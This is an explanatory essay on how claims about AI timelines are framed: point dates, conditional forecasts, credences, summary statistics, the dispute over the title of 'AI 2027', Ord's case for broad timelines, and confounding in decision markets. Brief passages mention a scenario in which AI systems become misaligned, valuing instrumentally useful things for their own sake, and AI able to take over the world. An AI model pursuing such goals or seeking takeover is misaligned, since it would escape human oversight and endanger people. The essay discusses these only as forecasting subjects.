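# Predictions, conditional forecasts and probabilities in claims about AI timelines

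## What kinds of claim are made about when transformative AI will arrive?

An AI timeline is an estimate of how long artificial intelligence will take to reach some level of ability, or to have some effect on the world. Academics, executives, bloggers and professional forecasters publish such estimates, which have mostly moved earlier over the past five years. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found this shift in surveys of experts, in prediction markets and in models that project from computing power. Most public argument is about whose date is right, although two people can give different dates or numbers without disagreeing, because they are making different kinds of claim.

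Consider one forecast in three wordings:

- "It will arrive in 2027."
- "It will arrive in 2027 unless somebody slows development."
- "I give 45% to arrival by the end of 2027."

Claims about when transformative AI will arrive include point predictions, conditional forecasts and probabilities. A point prediction gives one date or outcome and no probability. A conditional forecast gives a date that applies only under a stated condition, such as nobody intervening. A probability leaves more than one outcome open and reports how strongly the forecaster believes in one of them. The same forecaster could make all three kinds of claim in one week, and many listeners would take them to mean the same thing.

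### What is supposed to arrive

All three wordings leave "it" undefined. Often "it" is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out this idea for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and added some more concrete tests. Under one test, AI would count if it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of human workers. Readers tended to imagine a smaller effect, which Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, attributed partly to loose use of the phrase "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the first Industrial Revolution changed them far more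 than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do, regardless of its effect on the world, and definitions vary. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) leaves out economic value and defines AGI as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult's mind, measured with tests adapted from human psychology. Karnofsky pointed out that AI could be transformative without being general if it greatly sped up a few important sciences but remained poor at everything else.

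A forecast of "AGI by 2027" that doesn't define AGI could already be true, or could still be a long way from coming true. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition or a test, and there is no generally accepted test. A week later Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

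Forecasters try to avoid this by choosing a milestone, meaning a defined level of AI capability or impact, and forecasting when it will arrive. Even when the capability is well defined, a forecast could refer to any of three stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish. The capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, people build it into widely used products. Later still, it begins to affect productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

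The length of the gaps between stages is uncertain. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged adoption by two to four decades. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and sufficiently capable AI systems might speed up their own deployment. Surveys are only a rough guide to these gaps. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median date for a 50% chance was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69 years between those dates are not a reliable estimate of deployment time, since Sarma and colleagues also list the gap among the effects of how a survey frames its question.

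The word "transformative" is also ambiguous. Muehlhauser noted that by 1810 the eventual impact of the Industrial Revolution may have been more or less guaranteed, although most of it had yet to happen. Someone who says that transformative AI will arrive by 2030 might mean that the transformation will be under way by then, or only that it will be too late to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, counted six events that people have in mind when they discuss timelines. They range from the development of a system with particular capabilities, through the point at which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, to the death of everyone. Readers can compare claims about timing only if they know which event each claim refers to.

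### Degrees of belief

The 45% in the third wording is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Philosophers have long used betting to define such numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes an analysis by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in which a credence is the price at which someone would either buy or sell a bet. Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027 and nothing otherwise. A forecaster with a credence of 45% would be equally willing to buy or sell that ticket for $45. Someone who would buy at $30 but sell only at $60 may have an opinion too vague for one number.

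A bet is a poor measure of belief when the event would change what the prize is worth, and this weakness in the analysis matters particularly for AI. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, when the money would have been worthless. A bet that AI will transform the economy has some of the same problem, because nobody knows what $100 would buy afterwards. The usual solution is to ask what price the forecaster considers fair to both sides, whether or not she places the bet.

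A credence about one deadline is part of a probability distribution, which divides a person's belief among every possible arrival year and the possibility that transformative AI never arrives. The probabilities must add up to 100%, which is one of the basic norms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. They must also be consistent with each other, so a forecaster who gives 45% to arrival by the end of 2027 and a further 20% to arrival during 2028 is committed to 65% for arrival by the end of 2028.

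Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published distributions of this kind in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, for a milestone called Automated Coder. This is AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. All three belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They used the same model, but each chose his own settings and then adjusted the result by judgment.

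| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three middle dates are only about two years apart, but the dates in the last column differ much more. Lifland left a 10% chance that the milestone would come after October 2070 or never, while Kokotajlo put the same chance on anything later than April 2030. If each had published only his middle date, readers would not have seen this difference.

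### Dates and probabilities, with and without conditions

The three opening wordings differ in two independent ways, so they don't fall on a single scale from bold to cautious. A claim can give a date or a probability, and it can be unconditional or depend on some condition.

An unconditional forecast is about what will actually happen, taking likely policy responses into account. A policy-conditional forecast is about what will happen if governments or companies adopt a stated policy, or if they do not. The most common condition is the no-slowdown condition, which assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of claim, one more than in the opening list.

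| | Unconditional | Conditional on no slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| **Date** | "It will arrive in 2027." | "It will arrive in 2027 unless somebody slows development." |
| **Probability** | "I give 45% to arrival by the end of 2027." | "If nobody slows development, I give 60% to arrival by the end of 2027." |

The new entry, at the bottom right, is a conditional credence. It too can be expressed as a bet, an idea the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits to de Finetti. The forecaster pays $60 for a ticket worth $100 if transformative AI arrives in time. If somebody slows development, the bet is off and the seller returns the $60. The price therefore reflects only what she expects if nobody slows development.

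Published claims fall into all four cells, though not always neatly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) notes that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each predicted AGI within five years. These predictions give a date, or at least a deadline, without a probability or a condition. Karnofsky claimed in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and stated no condition. The August figures for Automated Coder are conditional probabilities, since they assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Purely conditional dates are harder to find. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), comes close. It says that AI that can replace human AI researchers will "likely arrive" in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate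 slowdown, though the word "likely" makes this partly a claim about probability.

A claim that states no condition may still be conditional. In the August post, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted that they had not made clear whether their earlier forecasts adjusted for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention. Their supplementary materials implied that the forecasts did, but in practice they had given the matter little thought, and some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. If professional forecasters can leave this unclear, readers should be slow to assume that an executive's remark in an interview is unconditional.

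Scenarios are a separate kind of claim from those in the table. A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail, and its author may or may not present it as the most likely one. *AI 2027* is, in its authors' words, "one of many possible futures". Each added detail lowers the probability of the whole scenario or leaves it unchanged. Readers therefore can't infer from a scenario in which transformative AI arrives in 2027 the probability its author assigns to arrival in that year. Scenarios can still be useful, and Sarma and colleagues compare them to the contingencies that defence planners prepare for, such as a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely they are.

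### How 60% and 45% can be the same opinion

The two probabilities in the table are linked by a piece of arithmetic, the law of total probability. It states that the overall probability of an event is the average of its probabilities under each possible condition, weighted by how likely each condition is. With "slowdown" for a substantial deliberate slowdown, and "arrival" for arrival by the end of 2027:

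P(arrival) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrival if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival if slowdown)

Suppose that a forecaster gives arrival a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that she puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. Then:

P(arrival) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.45

It may help to picture 100 equally likely futures. In 70 of them, nobody slows development, and transformative AI arrives by the date in question in 42 of those. In the other 30, somebody slows it, and transformative AI arrives by that date in 3. In total, it arrives by that date in 45 of the 100 futures.

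Both figures describe this forecaster's opinion, so she could tell one audience 60% and another 45% without changing her mind. Two people who argue with each other by citing these different figures may still agree about the technology, the chance of a slowdown, and what a slowdown would do.

Forecasters can also agree on the overall probability but disagree about the effect of a slowdown. Another forecaster might give transformative AI a 90% chance without a slowdown and no chance with one, and put the chance of a slowdown at 50%. His overall probability is also 45%, but he thinks a slowdown would rule it out and she does not. The overall probability can also change without any news about AI. If the first forecaster comes to think a slowdown is 50% likely, her 45% falls to 35%, although her view of the technology hasn't changed.

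A date without a probability cannot be used in this calculation. Taken literally, "it will arrive in 2027 unless somebody slows development" means that the chance of arrival in 2027 is 100% if nobody slows development, whereas the first forecaster puts it at 60%. Probably few of the people who say such things are that certain.

The 60% and the 10% are more useful than the 45% for weighing a policy because, as Sarma and colleagues complain, a single overall probability tells a decision-maker little about what an action would change. The kind of claim also determines what counts as a mistake when judging forecasters. If governments impose a slowdown and 2028 begins without transformative AI, the prediction that gave only a date was wrong, the 45% was neither right nor wrong, and the 60% was not tested because it assumed no slowdown.

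## What does a single predicted year stand for?

A forecaster who names one year has usually picked a point from a probability distribution, and several points are sensible choices. The mode is the most likely date. The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely. The mean is the average of all the possible dates, weighted by their probabilities. The three are the same on a bell curve, but distributions for AI tend to be lopsided, because AI can't arrive before today but could arrive many decades from now. The three can then be years apart.

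### Choosing between the mode, the median and the mean

If a forecaster must name one date and pay a fine for missing it, the best date to name depends on how large the fine is for each size of error.

- If the fine is proportional to the error, she should name the median. Moving her guess a day later saves money in every future where AI arrives after that date, and costs the same amount in every future where it arrives before. She should keep moving until the two are equally likely.
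- If the fine grows with the square of the error, a ten-year miss costs a hundred times as much as a one-year miss. Distant dates then pull her guess towards them, and the best guess is the mean.
- If the fine is the same for every miss, however large, she should name the year with the best chance of being exactly right, which is the mode.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, concluded that anyone who wants a useful point forecast must tell the forecaster either the scoring function, which sets the penalty for error, or which summary of their probability distribution to give, such as the mean or median. People who ask AI researchers when something will happen rarely do either.

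The mode is also hard to score. Time is continuous, so the chance of hitting an exact instant is zero, and somebody has to decide how close counts as a hit. If anything within six months counts, the best guess is the middle of the most likely twelve-month window, which may not be the peak of the probability curve. Heinrich proved in 2014 that no scoring function makes the exact mode the best answer in general, and *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) extends the result to indirect methods of eliciting the mode. A most likely calendar year is easier to score than a most likely instant, but it depends on where calendar years begin.

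An invented example shows how much the summaries can differ. In April 2025 a forecaster describes the wait for transformative AI with a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. This distribution is a common choice for quantities that cannot be negative and have a long upper tail. Her median wait, m, is 4 years, and the spread, σ, is 0.8.

| Summary | Formula | Wait | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
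|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | m × e^(−σ²) | 2.1 years | May 2027 | 21% |
| Median | m | 4 years | April 2029 | 50% |
| Mean | m × e^(σ²/2) | 5.5 years | October 2030 | 66% |

She could honestly give 2027, 2029 or 2030 as her answer. She thinks AI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other year, but she gives that year only a 17% chance and thinks there is a 68% chance that AI arrives later.

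Suppose she also allows a 10% chance that transformative AI never arrives, and leaves the shape of the rest unchanged. Her median moves to late September 2029. She no longer has a mean date, because any chance of "never", however small, makes the average wait infinite. A forecaster who quotes a mean is therefore either certain that transformative AI will arrive or averaging only the futures in which it does. Her most likely year is still 2027, now at 15%. If she divided time into months instead, the most likely month would have about 1.3%, and "never" would be the most likely outcome. The median is less sensitive to these choices than the mean or the most likely date, which is a good reason to prefer it when there is room for only one number.

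### The title of *AI 2027*

The best-known dispute over a single year concerns the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI automates its own research during 2027 and far surpasses humans by about the end of that year. Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2027 for AGI when the group began its first draft in January 2024, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The authors still considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year, so the year in the title was now roughly the group's mode rather than Kokotajlo's median. Scott Alexander, a co-author, subtitled his Astral Codex Ten launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

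*Comments on "AI 2027"* (Randaly, 2025), posted within days of the forecast, called it "very odd" to name the forecast after a year earlier than the forecasters' own medians. It argued that if those medians were right, events would discredit the warning just before people needed it. Lifland replied that every author gave at least about a 20% chance of a superhuman coder (roughly, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers) by 2027, and that Kokotajlo gave nearly 50%. He thought this made 2027 about as defensible as 2028. He added that the group had already spent more than a year on the project when Kokotajlo's median moved, and that changing the date would have taken a lot of work. He conceded that perhaps they should have lengthened the story anyway.

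Kokotajlo's median kept moving later. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, quotes him saying that it moved from 2028 to 2029 because of better models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. In November 2025 he wrote on X that his forecast was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had criticised the scenario from the start, treated its co-creator's revision as a retraction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry that he had been "sold a bill of goods". Marcus thought that the United States had been building its AI policy, and much of its economy, around a myth.

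Kokotajlo had moved his median by about two years, which isn't the same as postponing an event that had a date. Marcus also wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, although a median of around 2030 means close to even odds. Marcus made a point prediction that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term", while Kokotajlo's distribution in early 2026 gave a 28% chance that it would arrive in that term. A story about a missed date hides this disagreement.

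In a note added to the scenario's front page on 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive, that 2027 was their modal year at publication, and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

Despite this, confusion arose again after the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model in December, when several newspapers reported that the group had delayed its prediction. In January 2026, the project published a correction that listed articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*, and also criticized the *Washington Post*. Some of the articles implied that the authors had once been confident of 2027. Most compared the old mode with a new median, or with the new model's output at median settings. Most also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's settings. The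 Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* put the new date in the 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", but also quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication, which undermines the comparison.

The size of the delay depends heavily on which numbers go into the subtraction. The philosopher Toby Ord discussed Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, and put its peak in 2028. With that figure, Kokotajlo's change of mind looks like this:

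| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mode, new mode | 2027 | 2028 | about 1 year |
| Old median, new median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Old mode, new median | 2027 | December 2030 | about 3½ years |

The first two rows describe the change fairly. His distribution had a longer tail than before, so the median moved more than the mode did. The last row combines a change in his views with a switch from one statistic to another. The AI Futures Project accepted some responsibility for the mistake, since it had not prominently reported its old medians or its new mode.

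### How the two forecasters' medians moved

The same correction gives a longer record of when Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AGI would be 50% likely to have arrived.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| End of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
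| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The oldest entries are reconstructions. Kokotajlo's 2070, for instance, is a guess at the median implied by his earlier 30% probability of human-level AI by 2040. The definition of the milestone also changes slightly over the years.

Even so, the delay that made headlines was much smaller than the earlier shift toward shorter timelines. Lifland shortened his median timeline by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, then lengthened it by about four. He shortened it at first because he had badly underestimated AI progress on two benchmarks, one of them in mathematics, and later because early versions of the group's own model gave shorter timelines than he expected. Corrections to that model, and then a new model, led him to lengthen it. Kokotajlo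 lengthened his timelines in February 2025, mainly because Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, persuaded him with an argument about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project had moved both men's medians for automated coding earlier again.

### Did the title mislead?

The accusation that the authors hid what they believed has little support. They published their medians alongside the scenario and put caveats in its footnotes and expandable boxes. When Lifland asked what had made the scenario seem confident, Randaly withdrew the word "confident" and said "precise" would have been more accurate.

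The title is harder to defend as communication. Far more people see a title than open a footnote, and they can't tell from a bare year that it is a mode. Ord observed that academics may hope people will hear a named year as a median, but that most people hear it as the moment they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. The authors' best reply is that a later year would have misled in another way. If each of them saw at least a 20% chance of a superhuman coder by 2027, a scenario set in 2031 would have given governments the impression that they had time which they might not have. This is a good argument for writing about 2027, but it doesn't show that the year had to appear in the title without a probability. "The most likely year, though probably later" would have fairly described what the authors thought.

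### Two traps in reading a scenario

A scenario's date is part of a story, and each uncertain detail added to the story makes the whole less likely to happen. Suppose a scenario contains ten developments, each 80% likely given everything before it. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. With ten more such developments, it falls to about 1%.

Lifland described this trade-off in episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people something to test and argue with. On the largest questions, such as the timeline and whether the AIs would be misaligned, the authors tried to choose what they thought most likely. On smaller ones they forced themselves to pick something. Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the scenario's particular outcome, in which the AIs come to value, for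 their own sake, things that are useful for almost any purpose. Kokotajlo had made a similar point about an earlier scenario in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He was guessing a plausible continuation of each year, without being confident that every part would happen.

Marcus originally objected, among other things, that the future would very probably not unfold as *AI 2027* describes. This is true of any scenario with as much detail, including one in which AI progress stalls, so it counts for little against the date. To dispute the date, a critic has to argue that arrival in or around 2027 is unlikely by any route. Marcus made that argument separately, saying that current AI is much weaker than its promoters believe.

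The other trap lies in how people write scenarios. A natural method is to repeatedly ask what is most likely to happen next and write it down, but the result can be very different from what the writer expects overall. Lifland gave the example of a wild event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who follows this method never includes the event, because in each month it most likely doesn't happen. But the chance of at least one such event over three years is 67%, so the finished story is too calm.

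The same method can produce an end date that is too early. Suppose that transformative AI requires five steps, one after another, beginning in April 2025. Each has a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking a year, independently of the others. A writer who always picks the more likely duration gives each step six months and predicts arrival in October 2027. But the probability that all five steps are quick is only 8%. The most likely outcome, with a probability of 35%, is that three steps are quick and two are slow, which puts arrival in October 2028. The error shrinks if the steps tend to be quick or slow together. If a single cause made all five quick or all five slow, October 2027 would be the most likely date.

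*AI 2027* was more exposed to the first version of this problem than to the second. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried to avoid a story in which too little happens, and had probably not gone far enough. But the year came from Kokotajlo's overall median, not from adding up likely steps, and the project's separate forecasts mainly helped to space out the milestones around it.

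### Ord's case for broad timelines

Careful labelling would have prevented most of the errors in the press, but Ord thinks that no single number is a good summary of a distribution as wide as Kokotajlo's. The curve peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median of 2030 is an unremarkable point on the slope. In 2026, describing that median as "four years" would suggest to a listener something between three and five years, but his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10%, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

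Ord argues that nearly everyone should have a distribution of this general shape, because well-informed people have disagreed about timelines for years, using evidence from different fields that no one person is well placed to judge. If you hold a narrow range, you are treating it as very unlikely that some of those people understand the question better than you do. Many of the experts are also individually uncertain, including those with a reputation for short timelines. Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

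People who share a distribution this wide can seem to disagree. Someone worried about catastrophe might say that AI could transform the world within a few years, and a more conservative commentator might answer that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true on Ord's distribution, and he suspects that much of the public argument consists of people describing different parts of similar distributions.

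For planning, Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms. It gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared. Ord wants governments to do much more to prepare for early arrival, when society will be least ready. He warns them against choosing whichever timeline in the credible range is most convenient, which he compares to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, since the uncertainty will probably last until the events happen.

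By contrast, Ord thinks people who already work on AI risk may be betting too heavily on early arrival and neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or building an organisation. For example, a book takes about five years to have much influence. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth. He also advises people to be slower to tailor their plans to today's politicians and leading companies. By 2035 the United States will have had two more presidential elections, and China may have had over a decade to build its own chip industry in response to export controls.

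Some readers who commented on the essay accepted the wide distribution but still rejected this advice, mainly because they thought work on early scenarios does more good per hour. If AI comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, the relevant systems will resemble today's, and the danger is probably greater. Work on early scenarios also tends to remain useful if AI comes late, whereas long projects are often useless if it comes early. Ord gives a 20% chance that AI arrives within five years and an 80% chance that it arrives later. A project that helps only in the early case is therefore a better choice than one that helps only in the late case if it would do more than four times as much good in its own case. Ord agrees that direct work on AI risk is more valuable now because it is neglected, and thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.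 But he also thinks the advantages of slow projects sometimes outweigh both considerations, especially when a project could do a very large amount of good. Giving What We Can, a slow project he co-founded in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities, had more than 10,000 members 17 years later. Ord and these readers disagree about how large the advantages of each kind of work are, which a distribution over dates doesn't measure.

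Other commenters objected to the milestone because nobody can observe the moment at which AI becomes able to take over the world, and people could dispute for years whether it had passed. Ord's essay compares such thresholds to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers planning a route from the valley can usefully discuss when they will be inside the cloud, even though they won't be able to say which step took them into it. This is a reasonable defence of using a vague milestone to decide whether to begin a five-year project, but a weaker defence of using one to settle a bet or judge a forecaster's record.

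A forecaster can give two dates and their probabilities in one sentence, which helps if, as some complain, most people can't absorb a probability distribution in conversation. Ord could say that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance of arriving by 2038.

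## What does a forecast with a policy condition say?

A distribution over dates, however broad, describes what a forecaster expects to happen. A government deciding whether to pause AI development wants to know what would happen if it paused, and many policy-conditional forecasts estimate something slightly different.

### The called-off bet

The conditional probability of Y given X, written P(Y | X), is the share of X's probability in which Y happens too:

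P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

The forecaster in the earlier example gave a 70% chance to no slowdown, and a 42% chance to both no slowdown and transformative AI arriving by the end of 2027. Dividing 42 by 70 gives 60%, her probability that transformative AI arrives by then if nobody slows development. This matches the $60 she would pay for a $100 ticket in de Finetti's called-off bet, which is refunded if somebody does.

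She can check that price by building the same bet out of two ordinary ones. One ticket pays $100 if AI arrives in time and nobody slows it, and is worth $42 to her. The other pays $60 if somebody slows it, and is worth 30% of $60, or $18. Together they are worth $60, and they pay the same as the called-off bet in every case: $100 if AI arrives in time without a slowdown, nothing if it is late without one, and $60 if there is a slowdown. If she were willing to pay $70 for the called-off bet, the second ticket in the matching pair would have to pay $70, which would make it worth $21 to her. Someone could then sell her the called-off bet for $70, buy the pair from her for $63, and keep $7 whatever happened.

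The refund lets her ignore every future in which somebody slows development, but not the reasons why nobody did.

### Two meanings of "if"

Philosophers often compare two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is almost certainly true, because somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is true only if a second assassin was waiting. The first sentence, an indicative conditional, is about what to believe on learning that Oswald was innocent. The second, a subjunctive conditional, is about what would have happened if he had acted differently.

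"If a pause happens, AI will arrive early" says what to expect on learning that a pause has happened, while "if we were to impose a pause, AI would arrive early" says what imposing one would lead to. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the second kind of claim its own notation, P(Y | do(X)), for the probability of Y when somebody intervenes to bring about X. The ordinary P(Y | X) is the probability of Y for someone who only observes that X has happened.

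A conditional probability can differ greatly from a causal effect. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a 2025 post by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, reports that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomized trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all. Wealth and health are confounders, meaning they affect both vitamin D levels and survival.

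For AI the obvious confounder is the speed of progress, since governments are more likely to pause something that alarms them. Suppose that progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that a pause follows in 80% of fast worlds and 10% of slow ones. In 2,000 equally likely futures:

| Progress | Pause | Futures | Early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Yes | 800 | 400 (50%) |
| Fast | No | 200 | 180 (90%) |
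| Slow | Yes | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| Slow | No | 900 | 90 (10%) |

AI arrives early in 45% of the futures with a pause (405 of 900) and in about 25% of those without one (270 of 1,100). A forecaster who reported these two percentages would be accurate, but a reader could easily conclude from them that pauses bring AI forward.

But a pause makes early arrival less likely in both fast and slow futures. If governments never imposed one, AI would arrive early in 900 fast futures and 100 slow ones, or 50% of the 2,000. If they imposed one in every future, it would arrive early in 500 fast futures and 50 slow ones, or 27.5%.

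The two calculations average the same percentages with different weights. With z standing for the speed of progress:

P(early | pause) = Σ P(early | pause, z) × P(z | pause)

P(early | do(pause)) = Σ P(early | pause, z) × P(z)

The first line weights each speed by how common it is among futures with a pause, 89% of which are fast. The second weights each speed by how common it is overall. The two lines agree if pauses are equally likely at both speeds. The forecaster's 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one therefore measure the effect of a slowdown only if nothing that makes a slowdown likely also affects when AI arrives.

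### Betting on decisions

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using called-off bets to advise on decisions. A decision market has one set of bets for each option, and the bets on every option that the decision-maker rejects are cancelled. *Conditional Markets*, a set of Hanson's slides from 2002, pairs decisions with measures of success, such as moving American troops with war deaths, or firing a chief executive with the company's stock price. Hanson called government by this method "futarchy".

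A conditional price reflects what a decision would reveal as well as what it would cause. Dynomight gives the example of two markets on Tesla's stock price six months ahead, which the board might compare when deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. Bets in one count only if the board fires him, and bets in the other count only if he stays. Traders might think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but also have heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates Musk enough to wreck the company. Firing him would suggest that the rumour was true, so the price conditional on firing could be low even if firing him would help.

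The problem also arises in real markets. In 2022, one market that used internet points instead of money gave an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and an implied 5.4% chance if it didn't. Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, thought the most likely explanation was that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes with Russian aircraft. But the same probabilities could appear if a no-fly zone had no effect on the risk, and declaring one only showed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and would take other risks.

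A market can favour the worse option even if the decision-makers promise to follow it, so that their decision reveals nothing about them. Dynomight showed this with an example about two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher-priced contracts, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund contracts on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for contracts on coin B, because other traders may discover which way it lands. If it always lands heads, its price will then rise and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

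Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't solve this as long as a low final price cancels the bets. Two traders might agree about every future in which the bets stand and disagree only about futures in which they are canceled. They would pay the same for a contract under any payout rule, even though one thinks heads is more likely overall than the other does.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, then ran the coin market and announced the truth about coin B a day before trading closed. Before the announcement, traders bid coin B's price far above coin A's. Dynomight acknowledged that the prices were right by the close, but described a variant in which the bias would last to the end because trading could stop on any day without warning. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agreed that prices would be biased in both versions but thought that real decision markets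 could avoid the problem. He attributes the bias to a sequence in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and somebody then uses that information to decide. He advises preventing this sequence by letting people with inside knowledge trade and by announcing a decision just before making it. If the time of the decision is uncertain, the market can offer "wait" as a third option at each possible moment.

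Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* includes a case in which the bias reverses the advice about whether to keep a chief executive. He designed that case to be as bad as possible, and found that the problem was rare across the other correlations he tried. This is reassuring for a company board that can let its members trade until the moment it decides. A forecast about pausing AI is much closer to the bad case. If someone gives a probability in 2026 for what follows a pause in 2028, two years of news about AI progress will arrive before governments decide, and some of it will be secret.

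### What the repairs cost

Choosing at random removes the confounding. If a coin flip decides whether to pause, pauses are equally common in fast and slow worlds, and the 45% in the example becomes 27.5%. But the market was meant to help someone make a good choice, so nobody wants to flip a coin every time. Dynomight suggested rolling a 20-sided die first. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin flip decides. Otherwise, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker chooses freely, using the market prices as a guide.

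Every trader has a reason to be honest only if the decision is partly random. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagined a manager who hires whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she is honest, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because she has improved only the forecast for A. She does better by pretending that B is incompetent, so that the manager hires A and pays her for improving A's forecast.

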